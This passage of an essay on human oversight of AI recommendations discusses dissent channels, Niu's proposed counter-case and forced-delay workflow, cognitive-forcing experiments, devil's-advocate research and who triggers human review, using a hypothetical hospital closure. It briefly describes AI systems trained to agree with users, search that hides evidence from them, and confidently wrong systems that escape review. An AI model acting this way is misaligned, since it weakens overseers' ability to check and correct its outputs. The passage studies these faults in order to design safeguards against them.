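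A better defence is that a dissent channel may have most of its effect before anyone uses it. A manager who knows that an employee can demand a written review has a reason to take the employee's doubt seriously when it is first raised. Harrison notes that the NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and can't count the disagreements that staff settle informally. The number of formal objections doesn't measure this effect either, since it can fall because managers listen or because employees are afraid.

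Publishing the reasons for decisions makes it harder to ignore an objection. Harrison reports that a Food and Drug Administration manager who rejects a recommendation must explain why in a memo, and that staff survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions more visible. POGO's *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short* recommends letting staff dissent anonymously and appeal rejections, and giving the public more information.

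An agency could also check whether its channel takes in dissent without acting on it. It could give outside experts a random sample of closed objections without revealing the outcomes. If the experts judged 20 of 50 objections sound, and the agency had acted on only one of those 20, the critics would be right about that channel.

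## A proposed workflow that records objections before approval

Employees who use an agency's dissent procedure have to start it themselves, often after the agency has taken a position. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, proposes making objection a routine step before approval. For high-stakes decisions, nobody could approve an AI system's recommendation until there was a written argument against it and a recorded ruling on that argument. Nobody appears to have tried the whole workflow, but researchers have tested several of its parts separately.

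### How officials keep the signature and lose control

Niu separates the right to decide from the capacity to process the information behind a decision, much as Aghion and Tirole separate formal from real authority. Chinese emperors had the right to decide but could not read every report from a vast territory. Niu describes three ways the officials around them gained control.

- Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao showed the emperor a deer and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him or kept quiet. He later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and the rest learned not to contradict him.
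- Under the Tang, the palace eunuchs who carried military documents came to decide which ones the emperor saw first. A report of a famine could not affect a military campaign if it arrived after he had approved the campaign.
- Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject it, but then he had to work out an answer himself, so he usually approved the draft.

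An AI system can combine all three. Training that rewards answers people like can teach a model to agree with its user. Search software picks the few documents the model reads, and the user never sees the rest. The model then writes a fluent draft that the user can approve in seconds but might need hours to check.

The history illustrates the idea but isn't evidence about software. Niu provides such evidence by comparing ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. As a country put more of its public services online, a public database became less likely to record any AI failure there. The main estimate uses 80 observations and is significant only at the 10% level. A second version is significant at the 5% level but relies on six countries. Digitisation had no clear relation to the rate of recorded failures.

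Niu suggests that efficient administrations may absorb failures internally, out of public view. They may also have fewer failures, and Niu concedes the data can't separate the two explanations. Niu calls the comparison a "plausibility probe", so the case for the workflow depends mostly on how well its parts perform.

### The four interventions

1. **A log of excluded evidence.** The system lists the documents it used, those its search found but ranked too low, and those it cut for length, with a standard reason for each exclusion.
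2. **Forced delay.** In high-risk cases the approver has to wait, and must request more evidence, inspect the sources or write down reasons before the action can go ahead.
3. **An independent safety function.** Its staff can block a release, and they do not depend on the people who deliver the system or try to improve its scores.
4. **A counter-case.** Each recommendation comes with a critique, and somebody records a ruling on it.

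Niu's safety function decides whether an organisation may release an AI system, but the same power could apply to a single decision. The paper does not specify who writes the counter-case, who rules on it or how long the delay lasts, so the example below uses invented details.

### A recommendation to close a hospital

A 300-bed hospital stands on an unstable slope. An AI system that uses data from ground sensors and building records estimates a 70% chance that the foundations will fail within two years, and recommends evacuating the hospital permanently. An unnecessary evacuation would leave the city without its hospital and scatter the staff to other jobs, and some frail patients may die during the transfer. But if the foundations fail while the hospital is still occupied, the building may collapse with people inside.

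The hospital immediately moves patients out of the east wing, where the ground is shifting fastest. It can bring them back within days, so this step needs no counter-case, and only the permanent order goes through the workflow.

| Day | Who acts | What they see | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structural engineer and head of intensive care | Sensor readings, building plans and patient records, but not the recommendation | Each files an estimate that nobody can alter later |
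| 2–4 | Any member of staff with relevant knowledge | The recommendation, its sources and the log of excluded documents | File objections, the most serious of which becomes the counter-case |
| 5 | Hospital director | The recommendation, the first estimates and the counter-case | Answers every objection in writing and approves or rejects the order |
| 6 | Safety office of the regional health authority | The whole file | Releases the order or blocks it |

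The engineer first estimates the risk at 20%. On day 2, the engineer checks the log and finds a 2019 ground survey that the search left out as "older than five years". According to the survey, two of the sensors stand on a loose slab that shifts after heavy rain. The engineer objects and asks for a new survey with separate instruments.

The director must say whether the slab could explain the readings, and why. If the director rejects the objection and approves the order, the safety office can still block it until the new survey is complete. The order also can't proceed until the waiting period has ended and every objection has an answer. The finance department enforces these rules by refusing to cancel any contract without a release number from the safety office.

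The log can list only documents that the search found. If the 2019 survey were in a filing cabinet, or in an unconnected tool as the analyst's note about the Minab school was, somebody would have to remember it.

### Forced delay and cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. Some participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, some had to answer before seeing it and could then revise, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. The simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

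| | AI suggestion with explanation | AI suggestion with forced reflection | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forced reflection recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost because of the wrong suggestions. The three methods did not differ significantly from one another.

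Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forced reflection and 67% with it. In every 100 decisions, forced reflection prevented about five mistakes where the AI was wrong and added about four where it was right. Forced reflection is worthwhile when following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Permanently closing a sound hospital probably does much more harm than rejecting a correct recommendation to close one, as long as the patients in most danger have already moved.

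Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so staff satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing one.

Making people answer first is less effective if they can revise their answer afterwards. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness statements. In the one case where the AI's verdict was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the first group saw the verdict and had to confirm or change their own judgment, only 43% were right, which was not statistically significantly different from the other group's 34% at that step.

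Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong verdict outright. Another 67 must have chosen a "medium" probability of guilt, the only other answer available. In a second experiment with 260 people, first judgments were also better, but final decisions were not.

A first judgment is therefore worth keeping unchanged, and someone else should see it. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party rule on disagreements between a person and the AI. For the same reason, the hospital engineer's 20% figure stays in the file unchanged and goes to both the director and the safety office.

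The same paper describes RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time. A second person has to validate any rating an official changes, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Niu's forced delay puts the extra work on approval instead.

The questions people have to answer during a delay also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans, some of which contained a planted error. People who got a question about a plan's hidden assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. Those who got a question about what would happen if a step changed accepted the most, although participants rated that question as more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no question, and asking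 both questions didn't help.

Forced reflection can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging that risk is much closer to deciding whether to close a hospital than choosing ingredients is. A review of the wider research, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), reports that several attempts to improve people's reliance on AI had no effect or made it worse.

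A delay alone may help by removing time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it. The difference is small, and a director who spends the five days on other work won't get this benefit. The evidence is much stronger for a delay with a specific task, such as a new survey, than for a delay alone.

### Weighing several options instead of one

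Cognitive forcing makes people reflect, but it still leads to a single recommendation. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) compares two imaginary friends. Bluster announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you propose and gives evidence for and against it. Miller considers cognitive forcing to be Bluster's approach with a pause added, and wants decision support to work like Prudence.

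In Miller's example, a system helps a doctor diagnose a skin lesion. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without choosing between them, and the doctor decides which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen shows that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it.

The hospital director would see several options, such as permanent evacuation, closing the east wing or strengthening the foundations, each with the evidence for and against it. The system would not show a 70% figure for the director to accept, and the director would be less likely to overlook a cheaper option just because the system had ranked it second.

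*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested a version of this design in two experiments. People decided more accurately and relied less on wrong output than with ordinary recommendations, but they also used correct output slightly less. Miller concedes that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that people may ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations. The design suits important decisions that come up rarely, such as whether to close a hospital, and not the review of a list of 1,000 targets.

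Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. The best reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it, which is roughly what a counter-case requires. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has found that an assigned critic, or devil's advocate, is a poor substitute for a person who really disagrees, although assigning someone is the easiest way to get a counter-case.

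Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes Nemeth's first experiment, in which groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Each participant favoured a low award. The researchers had scripted the other members' messages, and in some groups one member argued for a high award. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed this member was sincere and others believed the experimenter had assigned the member to play devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for their own position.

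*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to hold it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions to a management problem. When the experimenter assigned the role, even someone who believed the argument did not have this effect.

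These experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether a group reached the right decision. A study of 201 employees and managers by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey had a similar result. Groups of three whose members really disagreed were better at avoiding a one-sided search for information than groups that used a devil's advocate.

The first estimates in the hospital workflow therefore also identify who disagrees. The engineer who estimated 20% should write the counter-case, and the director should present it as the engineer's own view. If everybody's first estimate matches the system's, an assigned critic is the next best choice and should have to do substantial work. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, describes an investment firm whose staff spend several days writing the case against a purchase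 they have already chosen, then answer questions about it. The interviewee considers this close to real dissent.

An AI system could also write the case against the recommended action. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which, under the right conditions, an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member felt less isolated because the AI disagreed too. Another member thought it was better to save the effort if the decision came out the same.

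*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two uses of AI with 96 people in groups with unequal power. Counterarguments written by the AI made discussions more balanced and participants more satisfied. When the minority's own messages went through the AI, minority members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The hospital could therefore let an AI add arguments to the file if that AI makes different mistakes from the first system. The engineer's objection should stay in the engineer's own words.

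### Who calls in the human

Niu's delay applies to high-risk cases, so someone or something has to decide which cases qualify. If the AI system makes that decision, a serious mistake may never reach the workflow.

The governance adviser Shankar Siva raised this problem in July 2026 in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The FSB's draft guidance on AI gives examples of when a person should step in, such as when a system reports low confidence or software detects frustration in a customer's messages. Shankar objects that these signals come from the system under oversight, and that "a system that is confidently wrong will not summon its own supervisor". If many banks use the same model and rely on its confidence scores, a fault in the scores could stop all of them from noticing errors at the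 same time.

Suppose that a system recommends 60 irreversible actions a year and that six of the recommendations are wrong. The system assigns low confidence to two of the six and high confidence to the other four. If reviewers see only low-confidence cases, they can catch at most two errors. They could catch all six by reviewing every recommendation, but they would have to read all 60 files.

Shankar proposes asking whether three things are independent of the system: the trigger for human attention, the information the overseer receives, and the power to interrupt. If they are not, the organisation should treat the oversight as part of the system and compensate for the weakness.

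At the hospital, any order for a permanent closure could trigger the workflow, however confident the system is. The finance department can interrupt independently by refusing to cancel contracts. The information is harder to keep independent, because in Niu's proposal the system itself logs the excluded evidence. A separate document store could record what the search returned, and the engineer should read the sensors directly.

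The hospital also needs a way to trigger a review when the system wrongly reports that the slope is stable, since that mistake produces no order to review. Useful outside triggers would include a yearly survey by hand, a report of new cracks from any member of staff, and engineers' own checks of a random sample of the system's "no action" results.

### Delay, routine objections and obstruction

Niu accepts that verification and dissent slow organisations down, and doubts that competing companies will adopt such pauses voluntarily. Niu expects these pauses to come mainly from regulation and conditions in public contracts.

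If the chance of a collapse is 1 in 2,000 per day, a six-day process adds a risk of about 0.3%. If moving patients out of the east wing removes four-fifths of the danger to them, the wait carries a risk equivalent to about 0.06%, which seems acceptable for the chance to check a permanent decision. Where no temporary measure exists, as with a bleeding patient, the same delay could do more harm than the mistake it prevents.

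A compulsory counter-case also becomes routine, and a hospital director could learn to dismiss it, as commanders dismissed some of the alerts before the Minab strike. Each objection should therefore include a fact that somebody can check and the result that would settle the matter, as the engineer's does.

This problem gets worse as the number of files grows. At four hours per file, 60 irreversible actions a year take 240 hours to review. If cautious managers extend the rule to 600 lesser decisions, the total rises to 2,640 hours, more than one person's working year. Without more staff, reviewers will skim, and their written rulings will look alike. The safety office could measure the skimming by planting a serious objection in a few test files and counting how many reviewers respond to it.

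Some people will use the procedure to obstruct. A manager who wants the hospital to stay open could file a new objection every few days. A fixed period for objections and a single ruling on all of them would limit this, with an exception for new evidence. If the director misses the deadline, the decision should pass to the regional health authority, because cancelling the order would reward the delay.

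The safety office may also block too much, since people will blame it for a disaster it allowed but seldom for a sound order it stopped. Niu wants the office to show its independence through a record that includes blocked releases. Staff could meet that test by blocking a few harmless cases each year, which is the kind of distorted target Niu warns about elsewhere in the paper. Outside experts could instead check a sample of both blocked and released orders.

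The record also creates a danger for the people who object. Zhao Gao's test worked because it revealed who would say "deer", and a hostile director could use a file of signed estimates to identify objectors in the same way. Niu wants dissent to depend less on individual courage but proposes no rule against reprisals. The hospital would need one, and the safety office could withhold objectors' names from the director until the ruling is final. This would only partly protect the engineer, because few people in the hospital could have written an objection about a loose slab under two sensors.
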